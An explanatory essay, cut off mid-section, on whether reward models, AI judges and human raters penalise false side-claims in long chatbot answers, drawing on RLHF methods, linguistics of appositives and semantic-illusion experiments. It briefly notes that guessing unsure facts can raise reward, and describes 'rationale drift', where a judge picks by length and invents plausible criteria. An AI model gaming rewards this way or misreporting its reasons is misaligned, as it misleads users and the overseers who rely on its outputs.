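# Do reward models and human raters penalise false side-claims in long AI answers?

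## How long AI answers are scored, and what counts as a peripheral claim

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. Companies use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The score usually covers the whole answer, however long. But a single paragraph can contain twenty factual claims, of which perhaps four address the user's question. If a false claim among the others does not lower the score, this part of training does not teach the chatbot to get such claims right.

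Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. The chatbot correctly replies that air molecules scatter blue light more strongly than red light because blue light has a shorter wavelength, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky. It then adds that the effect is named after Lord Rayleigh, who "won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry". Rayleigh's prize was in Physics. A human rater or reward model then has to score an answer that explains the sky's colour well but gets a side fact wrong.

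### From a choice between two answers to a reward

This kind of training starts with a rater reading a prompt and two answers and recording which answer is better. That record is a preference pair. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert shows students a sample pair about why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains the role of wavelength, while the other refers vaguely to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater can choose between them on the main point alone. The choice is harder when both answers explain scattering properly but one gets a fact about a prize wrong.

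Few companies publish how their raters work, but NVIDIA does. Its *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 pairs of answers, which average about 1,700 characters each. Three to five people judged each pair. Each rater picked one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither answer valid, and then wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. The researchers forbade raters to use AI tools. They encouraged web searches to check facts but did not require them, so a rater could grade the Rayleigh answer without looking up the prize.

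After collecting the ratings, Wang and colleagues kept the three for each pair that agreed best with one another and averaged them. This is meant to remove careless raters, and on most pairs it probably does, but it can also remove a rater who noticed something the others missed. If one rater in five looks up the Nobel Prize and marks the answer down sharply, while the other four miss the mistake, the careful rating is the most likely to be dropped.

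Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models, that rankings can come from human raters, language models, or automatic comparison with a known correct answer.

The next step turns many such choices into a scoring rule. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each answer has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as p = exp(r), where r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives:

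P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.5 and the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 62% of the time. To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters so that the answers raters chose get high probabilities. They do this by minimising −log P for the chosen answer, averaged over all the pairs. In this example, −log P is 0.47 if the rater chose A and 0.97 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the parameters more than an expected one.

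The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A pair in which both answers contain the same false claim therefore does not compare the false version with the true one. Each pair also has only one verdict. If A explains scattering more clearly but gets the prize wrong, "A is better" does not record what the rater thought of the claim about the prize, and the formula does not use the rater's written reason.

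Most developers also reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected", according to Lambert. Meta used the size of the preference in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank. Without the grades, if two answers are otherwise equal, a slight preference based on the wrong prize is recorded the same way as a strong one. If a larger difference favours the answer with the error, the data contain no trace of the error.

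Once the reward model exists, it is used to train the chatbot. The chatbot produces several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes sampling 16 answers per prompt during reinforcement learning. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The most important detail for side-claims is that the reward applies to the whole response, so training makes the sentence about scattering and the sentence about the Nobel Prize more or less likely together.

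### Classifiers, generative reward models and AI judges

The reward model described so far is a classifier reward model. Developers build one by adding a small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. The number comes with no explanation, so if it drops slightly between two versions of an answer, only further experiments can show why.

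A generative reward model writes its assessment as text, often after some reasoning. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, takes a conversation and two candidate answers, assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them.

An AI judge is a general language model prompted with grading instructions. Usage varies: *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test built on legal questions, classes such judges as "general-purpose" generative reward models, and Lambert treats the two terms as near synonyms. They are still worth distinguishing, because a generative reward model has been trained specifically to judge, while an AI judge has only its general abilities and its instructions. Those instructions can matter a good deal. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chatbot test MT-Bench, which lists six qualities to consider: helpfulness,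 relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is only one of the six, and two others, depth and level of detail, reward the kind of material that tends to contain side-claims. The prompt does at least tell the judge to disregard length.

Several large developers have moved towards generative evaluators. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models for tasks without an easy automatic check. Instead, the model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by written rubrics and a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites evidence that generative reward models generalise better to unfamiliar material than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to game. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a version that also follows stated principles. NVIDIA still trained its evaluators on human preferences,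 drawn from HelpSteer3 and from votes by visitors to LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

It isn't settled whether classifiers or generative models judge better. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the top two scores on long answers were nearly equal, at 74.9 for a small classifier and 74.6 for GPT-4.1 acting as judge. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its generative model averaged 81.1 across two general benchmarks, against 79.1 for the best classifier tested, though the classifiers date from around 2024. A result about one kind of evaluator may not hold for another.

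### Main and peripheral claims

The main claim of an answer is the one that answers the question. A peripheral claim, or side-claim, is one that a writer could remove or correct without changing the answer to the question. For example, the blue-sky answer would still explain the colour without the Nobel Prize, but not without the scattering. Linguists make a related distinction when they call the part of an utterance that addresses the question under discussion its at-issue content.

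Whether a claim is peripheral depends on the question. If the user had asked which Nobel Prize Rayleigh won, "the 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" would be the main claim, and the answer would be wrong. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) have a language model rank the claims in an answer by their importance to the user's question, and instruct it to ignore whether the claims are true. Their example is a question about the number of planets in the solar system. Answering "nine" gets the main claim wrong. Swapping Earth and Venus in the accompanying list is also a mistake, but the user still learns that there are eight planets. If the user had asked for the planets in order, the swap would have been the serious error.

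Side-claims can make up most of a long answer. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to questions with a single correct answer, then split each answer into its component claims. The answers averaged about 22 claims, of which GPT-4o labelled roughly 4 vital, 8 "okay" and 10 less important. "Vital" doesn't mean exactly the same as "main", and a different labeller might draw the line elsewhere, but about four-fifths of the claims fell outside the vital group. A measure such as factual precision, the share of checked claims that evidence supports, counts every claim equally.

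The division works best on questions that have a definite answer and becomes less reliable as questions get broader. For open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington", the same procedure labelled about 11 of 29 claims vital. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation in a biography.

Centrality comes in degrees. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which covers critiques of philosophical positions rather than chatbot answers, uses a rubric that scores each claim under attack from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if the claim's being false would make the position collapse, and 0.5 if the position would suffer meaningfully but survive. Suppose the blue-sky answer had said that scattering weakens with the square of the wavelength, when it weakens with the fourth power. Correcting the exponent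 would leave the answer to "why is the sky blue?" intact, so the claim counts as peripheral. But it helps explain the colour, unlike the claim about the Nobel Prize, so it would presumably score higher on such a scale.

How central a claim is to an answer is also different from how much harm it can do if it is false. Wanner and colleagues argue that errors in key information do more damage because readers pay most attention to it. That is probably right as a rule, but some peripheral errors can do serious harm. For example, a user might ask whether paracetamol reduces swelling. The chatbot correctly says that it does little for swelling, but mentions in passing that adults can take up to 10 grams a day. The usual limit is 4 grams, and 10 can damage the liver. The dose is peripheral to the question, but it is the most dangerous claim in the answer. A hurried rater might reasonably overlook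 the wrong Nobel Prize, but it would be indefensible to overlook the dose because the user had asked about something else.

### How an error escapes a penalty

An answer with a false side-claim can still score well because the evaluator misses the error, notices it but gives it little weight, or penalises it but rewards something else more.

Going unnoticed is easy for the Rayleigh error, since the year is right and only the field is wrong. Raters would need to know the history or look it up. Automatic evaluators miss things as well, and where the error sits seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues planted false statements in answers of different lengths, GPT-4o as judge was generally less accurate on longer answers and on errors in the middle. The classifier they tested coped better with length but did best on errors near the end. (For a classifier, "notice" is only shorthand. It means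 that the score responds to the falsehood.)

Evaluators may discount false side-claims by design. The evaluator in *RightDiff* lists the differences between two answers and labels each as material or immaterial. A difference is material if it substantively affects factual correctness, reasoning or compliance with the prompt. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The training examples resolve conflicts by weighing how severe each violation is. Under such a scheme, a false claim about a Nobel Prize might count as a factual difference and still carry almost no weight in the verdict. Adding a search engine would not change this, because the evaluator already has the correct fact.

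An error is harder to spot when other qualities outweigh it, because it is still penalised. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what a reward model combines into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste. One slide, an illustration rather than an experiment, shows an annotator choosing between "Paris." and a version that adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer one, and nothing on the slide indicates that anyone checked the date.

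Using the earlier scores, let B, at 1.0, be the plain explanation of the blue sky, and let A, at 1.5, be the same explanation with the Rayleigh aside. Suppose the aside earns 0.8 for added interest and loses 0.3 for naming the wrong prize. Correcting "Chemistry" to "Physics" would raise the score to 1.8, and the formula predicts that raters would choose the corrected version over A about 57% of the time. But it also predicts that they would choose A over B about 62% of the time, so a chatbot that cannot reliably recall the prize would score better by guessing than by leaving out the aside. Developers can counter this by reducing the reward for extra material. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adjusts rewards for length and gives a bonus to concise answers of sufficient quality.

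Telling these cases apart takes more than one comparison. Scoring an answer with the false claim against the same answer with the claim corrected shows whether the error lowers the score. Scoring it against a version with no aside shows whether adding the aside raises the score despite the error. If correcting the claim makes no difference, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the evaluator missed the error or gave it no weight. To find out, they have to ask raters to mark errors or, for a generative model, read what it wrote before its verdict. Even the written reasoning is unreliable evidence. Chen and colleagues describe "rationale drift", in which a model trained only to pick the right winner learns to go by length or formatting and then produces plausible criteria to justify the choice.

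## Is a sentence true when one of its claims is false?

Suppose the answer about the blue sky includes this sentence: "The effect takes its name from Lord Rayleigh, who won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry." The claim about the name is true, but the prize was in Physics. Since at least 1892, when the German logician Gottlob Frege discussed such cases, philosophers and linguists have disagreed about whether the sentence as a whole is true. If it is, a rater who notices the error has found a slip in a true sentence, which is easier to forgive than a false sentence.

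The words after the comma form an appositive, a phrase or clause that adds information about a noun without helping to identify who or what the noun refers to. An appositive can be a relative clause, as here, or a noun phrase ("Lord Rayleigh, a physicist"). Linguists call a relative clause restrictive if it does help to identify the person or thing, as in "the physicist who explained the sky's colour".

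### One truth value or two

On the conjunction view, a sentence with an appositive works like two claims joined by "and", so it is true only if the claim in the main clause (M) and the claim in the aside (A) are both true. Syrett and Koev (2014), in *Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status*, trace this view from Frege to the philosophers Böer and Lycan, who held that "Dick, who is an expert on Austin, loves the Bonzo Dog Band" is false if Dick knows nothing about Austin, even if he loves the band. In the Rayleigh sentence, M is true and A is false, so the sentence is false on this view.

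On the multidimensional view, the sentence has two truth values, one for M and one for A, and the grammar doesn't combine them. The Rayleigh sentence is true in its main clause and false in its aside. Supporters of this view disagree about giving the whole sentence a single verdict. Bach (1999) thought that people pressed for one would go by the main clause and "tend to ignore" the aside, which makes the Rayleigh sentence true. Dever (2001) thought that such a sentence is partly right and partly wrong, and that we should resist giving it one overall value. Potts (2005) developed the most influential formal version, in which the speaker is committed to the aside but its meaning belongs to a separate dimension.

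Negation gives one reason to separate the main claim (M) from the aside (A). Someone who writes "It isn't true that the effect takes its name from Lord Rayleigh, who won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" denies the origin of the name but still claims that Rayleigh won the prize. If the sentence being denied simply meant "M and A", the denial would leave open that A is the false part. Listeners can also separate the two when they reply. Dillon, Frazier and Clifton, in *No longer an orphan*, give the example of a phone "which barely functions these days" and "is about to die". A listener can naturally reply "Yes, but it actually is functioning just fine", accepting the main clause and correcting the aside. "Yes, but his prize was in Physics" sounds just as natural as a reply to the Rayleigh sentence without the negation.

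Complete separation has its own problem with pronouns. In "Rayleigh, who worked with a chemist, published a paper with him", the word "him" is in the main clause but refers to the chemist mentioned in the aside. If the meanings of the main clause and the aside never interacted, it would be hard to explain how a reader works out who "him" is.

Later versions of the conjunction view try to keep a single truth value and still explain why asides behave differently. AnderBois and colleagues (2010) proposed that a speaker uses the main clause to suggest an addition to what everyone in the conversation accepts, and the listener can agree or refuse. The speaker imposes the aside, leaving the listener little room to negotiate. Schlenker (2021), in *Supplements without Bidimensionalism*, explores an alternative to Potts in which an aside can attach to the whole sentence even when it appears deep inside.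 The negated example then means "not M, and A", which is the right reading. The original Rayleigh sentence has no negation, and under both proposals it still needs both claims to be true.

A writer can also include the wrong prize without an aside: "Rayleigh's 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry honoured his work on gases." Rayleigh won no such prize. This raises an older dispute about sentences like "The king of France is bald". *Experimenting with the king of France* (Abrusán and Szendrői, 2013) describes the dispute before testing it. According to Bertrand Russell, the sentence includes the claim that France has exactly one king, so it is false. Peter Strawson objected that the speaker takes the king's existence for granted and doesn't assert it. Linguists call such a claim a presupposition. Strawson argued that when it fails, the sentence is neither true nor false. A third account, associated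 with Robert Stalnaker, is that the sentence both implies that the king exists and requires listeners to accept this already. The sentence about Rayleigh's gases is therefore false on Russell's account and neither true nor false on Strawson's. On Stalnaker's, it is false and the writer has also assumed something readers had no reason to accept.

### Which claim is at issue

Syrett and Koev call the main point of an utterance its at-issue content and treat the rest as secondary. The usual test is what a blunt denial applies to. If someone answers the Rayleigh sentence with "That's not true", most listeners will think they are denying the origin of the name. Someone who wanted to challenge the claim about the prize would more naturally interrupt with "Hey, wait a minute, his prize was in Physics." A related test is whether the content could answer the question that prompted the sentence.

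A claim that is not at issue can still matter most to the listener. Potts compared "Charlie, a pizza delivery person, is at the door!" with the same announcement about an axe murderer. In both, the main point is that Charlie is at the door, but only the aside helps the listener decide whether to open it. The paracetamol dose in the previous section is such a claim.

A claim's status can also depend on where it appears in the sentence. AnderBois and colleagues noticed that a listener can reply "No, he had lung cancer" to "He took care of his husband, who had prostate cancer". The reply sounds much worse when the same aside comes in the middle of a sentence.

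*Hey, wait a minute* (2025) turns these tests into predictions about language models. A model that follows the distinction should give a higher probability to replies about the main clause than to replies about the aside. It should also give a lower probability to a reply about the main clause after the words "Hey, wait a minute", because they signal a digression. These predictions concern which replies are natural, so a model could satisfy them even if its output doesn't depend on whether the aside is true.

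For people, too, knowing that an aside is not at issue doesn't settle whether it affects their judgement of the sentence's truth. AnderBois and colleagues hold that a false aside can make the sentence false, while Bach holds that people ignore the aside when judging whether the sentence is true. Both theories treat the aside as not at issue, so researchers have to measure at-issue status and truth judgements separately to choose between them.

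### Syrett and Koev's five experiments

Syrett and Koev did this with five groups of undergraduates, all native speakers of English from a linguistics participant pool. In the first experiment, 42 students read short dialogues in which one speaker said something like "My friend Sophie, a classical violinist, performed a piece by Mozart", and the other rejected part of it. The students chose whether the rejection should begin with "Hey, wait a minute" or "That's not true". They chose "Hey, wait a minute" 77% of the time when the rejection concerned the aside ("a classical violinist") and 54% of the time when it concerned the main clause. So the phrase by itself is a poor test of whether the rejected claim is an aside, probably because people also use it to disagree politely.

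The second experiment removed that choice by starting every rejection with "No". Thirty-eight students chose between "No, she's not" (a violinist), which denied the aside, and "No, she didn't" (perform the piece), which denied the main clause. Recordings gave each aside the pauses it would have in speech. The students picked the main clause 74% of the time. They picked the aside 35.5% of the time when it was a relative clause at the end of the sentence and 21.1% when it was a relative clause in the middle. For noun phrases, the figures were 25.0% at the end and 18.4% in the middle, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

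Another 48 students then read short stories that ended in a sentence with an aside, followed by "Why?" In one story, a dance company had chosen to audition Chloe, "who decided to dress in a classical ballet style". The students could pick an answer that explained the company's choice or one that explained Chloe's clothes. They picked the answer that explained the aside 67.1% of the time when the aside ended the sentence and 29.6% of the time when it came in the middle.

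The aside in the Rayleigh sentence is a relative clause at the end, the kind of aside that readers are most likely to treat as a separate point. Syrett and Koev suggest that such a clause can attach to the whole sentence and act almost as a second sentence. Its claim is the easiest to challenge because it is the most recent. If the chatbot had written "Lord Rayleigh, the 1904 Nobel laureate in Chemistry, gave the effect its name", the same error would be less prominent.

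The remaining two experiments were about truth. In one, 60 students judged sentences as true or false and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each student saw ten test sentences mixed with 29 others. Syrett and Koev had already checked with other students that the facts were common knowledge and reworded any that caused doubt. They varied the position of the false aside and made some of the falsehoods inflammatory.

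| Main clause | Aside | Example | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Australia, which is a continent, is in the Southern hemisphere. | 94% |
| True | False, in the middle | Australia, which is a planet, is in the Southern hemisphere. | 6% |
| True | False and inflammatory, in the middle | Australia, which is part of the Axis of Evil, is in the Southern hemisphere. | 16% |
| True | False, at the end | There is a continent named Australia, which is in the Northern hemisphere. | 2% |
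| False | True | Australia, which is a continent, is in the Northern hemisphere. | 3% |
| False | False | Australia, which is a planet, is in the Northern hemisphere. | 1% |

A false aside counted against a sentence about as much as a false main clause did. The students were also confident in their judgments, averaging at least 4.6 for every kind of test sentence, compared with 2.2 for obscure facts such as the location of a Cambodian province. The 16% for inflammatory falsehoods is surprising, because Bach had suggested in a footnote that people would count an aside against the sentence if it was long or important enough. A serious accusation should therefore have counted more than a silly mistake. If anything it counted less, though the difference from the other mid-sentence falsehoods was only borderline significant. Syrett and Koev think some students may have ignored the accusation because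 it was so plainly false and judged only the rest of the sentence.

With only two buttons, a student who thought "neither" would have had to press "False". So in the last experiment 25 students used a scale from −2 (false) to 2 (true), with 0 for sentences that were neither. Every test sentence had a true main clause and a false aside, as in "Harry Potter, a lawyer, is a character created by J.K. Rowling". The students gave the lowest score 83% of the time and chose 0 only 0.5% of the time. The average was −1.68, close to the −1.61 for conjunctions with one false half, such as "Spiders have two legs and spin complex webs". They also answered faster, taking 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 for the conjunctions.

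The same students also judged sentences with false presuppositions. "President Obama regrets not running for office in 2008" takes for granted that he didn't run, and sentences of this type averaged −1.59. Descriptions of things that don't exist gave more mixed results. Nearly everyone rejected a sentence about the king of New Jersey, while scores for one about "the state of Boston" were spread across the scale. Boston exists, and a reader can guess what the writer meant.

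These results count heavily against Bach's prediction that people ignore the aside, but less against the multidimensional view in general. As one of Syrett and Koev's reviewers pointed out, people might keep the two values separate while understanding the sentence and combine them only when they have to give a verdict. That would produce the same answers as conjunction. The response options also lacked "partly true", which Dever would presumably have chosen. The middle of the scale instead meant "neither true nor false", and students had practised using it on questions and sentence fragments. So the experiments are better evidence about verdicts than about grammar, but verdicts matter more for predicting what raters do.

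Later work found that asides do count for less when people judge how natural a sentence sounds. Duff, Anand and colleagues (2022, *In search of pragmatic discounting*) had 48 people rate sentences on a seven-point scale. Some sentences identified a man as "the one who was on the cruise", and longer versions added that it was the cruise Mary took to the Pacific Islands. The extra words lowered the ratings, but by less in an aside than in a restrictive clause.

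People seem to discount asides even when they are at issue. Kroll and Wagers (2017), in *Is working memory sensitive to at-issueness?*, used asides that answered the question under discussion to challenge the idea that listeners hold at-issue and other content in separate kinds of memory. Dillon and colleagues report that length mattered less in those asides too. Duff and colleagues add that asides at the end of a sentence, which are more often at issue, get the same discount as those in the middle. They also looked for the effect in direct quotations and in clauses beginning with "because", and didn't find it. A rater may therefore forgive a clumsy aside more easily than a clumsy main clause, but these studies are about clumsiness and give no reason to expect the same leniency towards a false aside.

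### What people mean by "false"

A person who presses "False" may be objecting to something other than the truth of the sentence. Coppock, in *Truth value judgments vs. validity judgments*, describes experiments in which people saw a picture of, say, five mugs and judged whether there were "at most six". That sentence is true, but in one experiment people judged such sentences false 76% of the time. One participant who marked a similar sentence true added that it was "a very weird thing to say". "Australia, which is a planet" is weird as well as wrong, so some of the students who rejected it may have been reacting to the weirdness. This is less of a concern for the example about Rayleigh's prize, where the mistake is ordinary. People might judge sentences with ordinary mistakes false less often, even when they spot the mistake.

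Verdicts also depend on whether readers can find a way to check the claim. Strawson could not call "The king of France is bald" true or false, but he admitted that a report that the king of France had visited an exhibition yesterday seemed simply false. He thought this was because the report is about the exhibition, which exists. The linguist Peter Lasersohn offered another explanation. If someone says that the king of France is sitting in this chair and the chair is empty, the listener can reject the sentence without settling whether France has a king. Kai von Fintel argued that the listener only needs to be able to check in principle. We can reject the claim that the king of France is visiting Australia this week without knowing who is there, because Australia exists and someone could look.

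Abrusán and Szendrői tested these ideas on 33 native English speakers. They presented the experiment as a trivia quiz and hid the sentences about non-existent people and things among twice as many ordinary true and false statements. Both what a sentence was about and whether readers could check it made a difference in negative sentences, but the differences predicted for positive sentences did not appear. They concluded that whether readers can check a sentence is the more basic factor, and that its topic matters because it affects what they can check.

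If the same is true of other claims, how a chatbot phrases an error could affect the rater's verdict. A rater who reads that the 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Rayleigh can look for his name on the list of winners. If the answer instead says that Rayleigh's Chemistry prize did not surprise his colleagues, the rater has to notice that the sentence wrongly assumes he won it. This is a guess, because Abrusán and Szendrői found no effect in positive sentences.

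The wording of the question judges are asked also matters. *The importance of being earnest* (Glossa Psycholinguistics) shows this with a story about a dice game. Anna rolls first, and a friend, Sue, announces the result before Kate has rolled. Anna's roll determines how good Sue's evidence is, and Kate's roll usually determines whether Sue turns out to be right. If Anna's roll leaves her a 12.5% chance of winning and she wins anyway, Sue has made a true statement on poor evidence. The researchers asked each participant one of six questions and analysed the replies of 1,069 people who had understood the story.

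People considered only the outcome when asked whether Sue's statement was true, whether her answer was correct or whether she was right. They also considered her evidence when asked whether the statement was natural, whether Sue was justified or whether she was trustworthy. Approval for "natural" rose steadily as the evidence improved, while approval for "justified" jumped when the evidence became conclusive. Even on the questions where evidence mattered, people gave Sue extra credit for being right by luck, except when they had to answer yes or no to whether she was trustworthy.

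Half the conditions used yes or no and half used a seven-point scale. The results were very similar, although the scale often needed far fewer participants to detect the same effect. This makes it less likely that Syrett and Koev's results depended on forcing a yes-or-no choice, though the dice story contained no false asides. Whether the question was about truth or something else made a larger difference. Syrett and Koev asked about truth, but a rater choosing the better of two answers is answering a much broader question, and none of the six wordings is close to it.

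### Overlooking what one knows

The readers discussed so far knew that the aside was false and had to decide what followed from that. Often people don't notice the false claim at all. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists the experiments on it up to 2001. In the original study, by Erickson and Mattson (1981), each question appeared on a screen for five seconds, and people missed the error 52% of the time. Only four of the questions contained such an error, so the exact figure means little. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to judge as true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%.

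The researchers checked afterwards what people knew, so ignorance can't explain the effect. They had also warned people that some names would be wrong. Nor were people noticing the errors and politely answering the question they thought the experimenter had meant to ask. If they had been, catching the errors should have been the easy task. But in a study by Reder and Kusbit (1991), people told to ignore any wrong words answered about 76% of the questions correctly, while those told to catch the wrong words answered only 42% to 62% correctly, depending on how many related details a question contained.

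How close the wrong word is to the right one matters more. Nobody in Erickson and Mattson's study was misled by a question in which Nixon took the animals on the ark. Names that sound alike can mislead too. According to *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, despite knowing that he was a jazz musician. "Chemistry" for "Physics" is a very close substitution, and this case is more misleading than most because the 1904 Chemistry prize went to William Ramsay, who discovered argon with Rayleigh.

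Brédart and Modolo (1988) tested whether people would catch more errors if the sentence drew attention to the wrong word. Working in French, they compared sentences like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark" with sentences like "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the ark". People missed the error 9.2% of the time when the opening phrase contained the wrong name, and 34.1% when it did not. The two kinds of sentence also differ in grammar, which might have made one harder to read, so Brédart and Docquier (1989) kept the word order the same and marked words with underlining and capital letters instead. People missed the error 13.5% of the time when the wrong word was marked, and 31.7% when another word was marked.

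Emphasis might simply make people more suspicious. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) found that capital letters worked partly by making people readier to object, even to sentences with nothing wrong in them, so a rater who flags more errors isn't always a better rater. In one of their experiments, capitals also improved people's ability to tell good sentences from bad, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

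The experiments closest to the Rayleigh sentence are in Baker and Wagner's *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (1987). Baker and Wagner put the same false claim either in the main clause or in an aside in the middle of the sentence. For example, in one sentence the main clause describes hieroglyphics as a kind of picture writing, and the aside is "which is usually associated with the Russians". The other version swaps the two claims. In the first experiment, 32 students listened to 64 sentences and had to say "false" if any part was false. On average, they caught 16.0 of 18 errors in main clauses (89%) and 14.6 of 18 in asides (81%).

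In the second experiment, 63 students read paragraphs of about 95 words at their own pace and underlined anything false. Baker and Wagner then tested whether each student knew the relevant facts and corrected the scores accordingly. Students caught 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in asides. To check that this wasn't just because the asides came earlier, Baker and Wagner rewrote the sentences so that "and" joined the two parts. Students then caught 78% of the errors in the first half and 79% of those in the second.

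The students had read the asides, too. In a later test, they recognised what the text had said in about 90% of cases, wherever the false fact had been. They had taken the information in without comparing it with what they knew. Even in the best condition, where they were told to look for errors, they missed a fifth of them after allowance for facts they didn't know.

Baker and Wagner's students missed more false asides than Syrett and Koev's did, but the results are consistent. Baker and Wagner often replaced one word with a closely related one, as in a sentence that called whales the largest amphibians on earth, while Syrett and Koev used mistakes that were hard to miss. People are less likely to notice an error in an aside than elsewhere in the sentence, but when they do notice it, they nearly always call the sentence false. The experiment doesn't show whether the few students who called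 Syrett and Koev's sentences true missed the error or decided that it didn't matter.

For a false aside to lower a truth judgement, then, the reader has to know the fact, notice the conflict and count it against the sentence:

P(judged false because of the aside) = P(knows) × P(notices, given knowledge) × P(counts it, given that it was noticed)

Suppose one rater in five knows which prize Rayleigh won. If 69% of those raters notice the mistake, as in Baker and Wagner's paragraphs, and 94% of those who notice it judge the sentence false because of it, as Syrett and Koev's mid-sentence results suggest, about 13% of all raters will reject the sentence because of the prize. This is only a rough illustration, because the one in five is invented and the other figures come from different tasks. In this example, most raters who overlook the false claim do so because they don't know which prize Rayleigh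 won or don't notice the mistake. Persuading every rater that asides matter would raise the figure only from 13% to 14%, while having every rater look up the prize could raise it several-fold.

### From a sentence to a long answer

In these experiments, grammar usually decided which claim was central, but in an AI answer the user's question does. If the chatbot had written "Lord Rayleigh won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" as a separate sentence, the prize would be the main claim and the sentence would be false on every theory above. But the prize would still be irrelevant to why the sky is blue. Syrett and Koev's students judged the truth of isolated sentences, with no user's question to make one claim more relevant than another, so their results don't show how people treat a claim that is grammatically central but peripheral to the answer. An earlier study by Baker and Anderson (1982),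 which Baker and Wagner describe, comes closer because importance depended on what the paragraph was about rather than on grammar. Readers were more likely to notice contradictions that involved the paragraph's main ideas than ones that involved details.

Raters probably miss more false side-claims than Baker and Wagner's students did, because they read longer texts and may be less alert to errors. The answers in NVIDIA's preference data are about three times as long as Baker and Wagner's paragraphs, and raters read two at a time. Baker and Wagner told their students that there were errors to find, and expected the difference between main clauses and asides to be larger in ordinary reading. Another of Baker's studies gives some evidence that alertness matters. It used a passage that described Ronald Reagan as a former governor of Montana. When Baker asked students to underline anything hard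 to understand, 24% noticed the error. When she warned them that some facts would conflict with what they knew, 51% did. Most of the students knew that he had been governor of California.

The conjunction rule also becomes much harsher as a text gets longer. Wanner and colleagues' paragraph-length answers averaged about 22 claims. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, all 22 would be true about 32% of the time (0.95^22). Anyone who treated a whole answer the way Syrett and Koev's students treated a sentence would then call about two-thirds of such answers false. The rule also can't help a rater choose between two answers that each contain one false aside, because it counts both as false.

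## Experiments in which people rated answers containing known errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how much factual errors lower an answer's overall rating. People and AI judges compared correct answers with answers containing deliberate mistakes, including the invented names and wrong numbers typical of false side-claims.

### Wu and Aji's twelve kinds of answer

Wu and Aji took 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, from a public set of 80. They left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that ordinary people could judge the answers. GPT-4 then answered each question in six ways:

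- correctly
- with one minor factual error
- with about three minor factual errors
- with about three major factual errors
- with a few spelling mistakes, like an advanced learner of English
- with frequent grammatical mistakes, like an intermediate learner

It wrote each version at about 100 words and again at about 50, which makes 12 kinds of answer. Wu and Aji read them all and edited any that lacked the intended mistakes.

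Pairing each kind of answer with every other kind, in both orders, on all 40 questions gives 12 × 11 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons. A total of 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, chose the better answer in each pair or called a tie. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 pairs, taking about two minutes over each. They were experts in English, not in the subject matter, and each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, were the AI judges.

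"Minor" is close to "peripheral" but doesn't mean the same thing. Wu and Aji's prompts for minor and major errors listed the same possibilities (made-up names, wrong numbers, incorrect facts and incorrect suggestions) and left GPT-4 to decide what counted as minor. Their sample minor-error answer about stress recommends ten hours' sleep and meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen". Deleting John Zen wouldn't change the advice, but the ten hours are part of it. The major-error version recommends ten cups of coffee a day and also includes an invented person, Dr. Monty Farquhar, who gives stress-relief seminars.

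### Elo ratings and what they imply

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. If two kinds of answer have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

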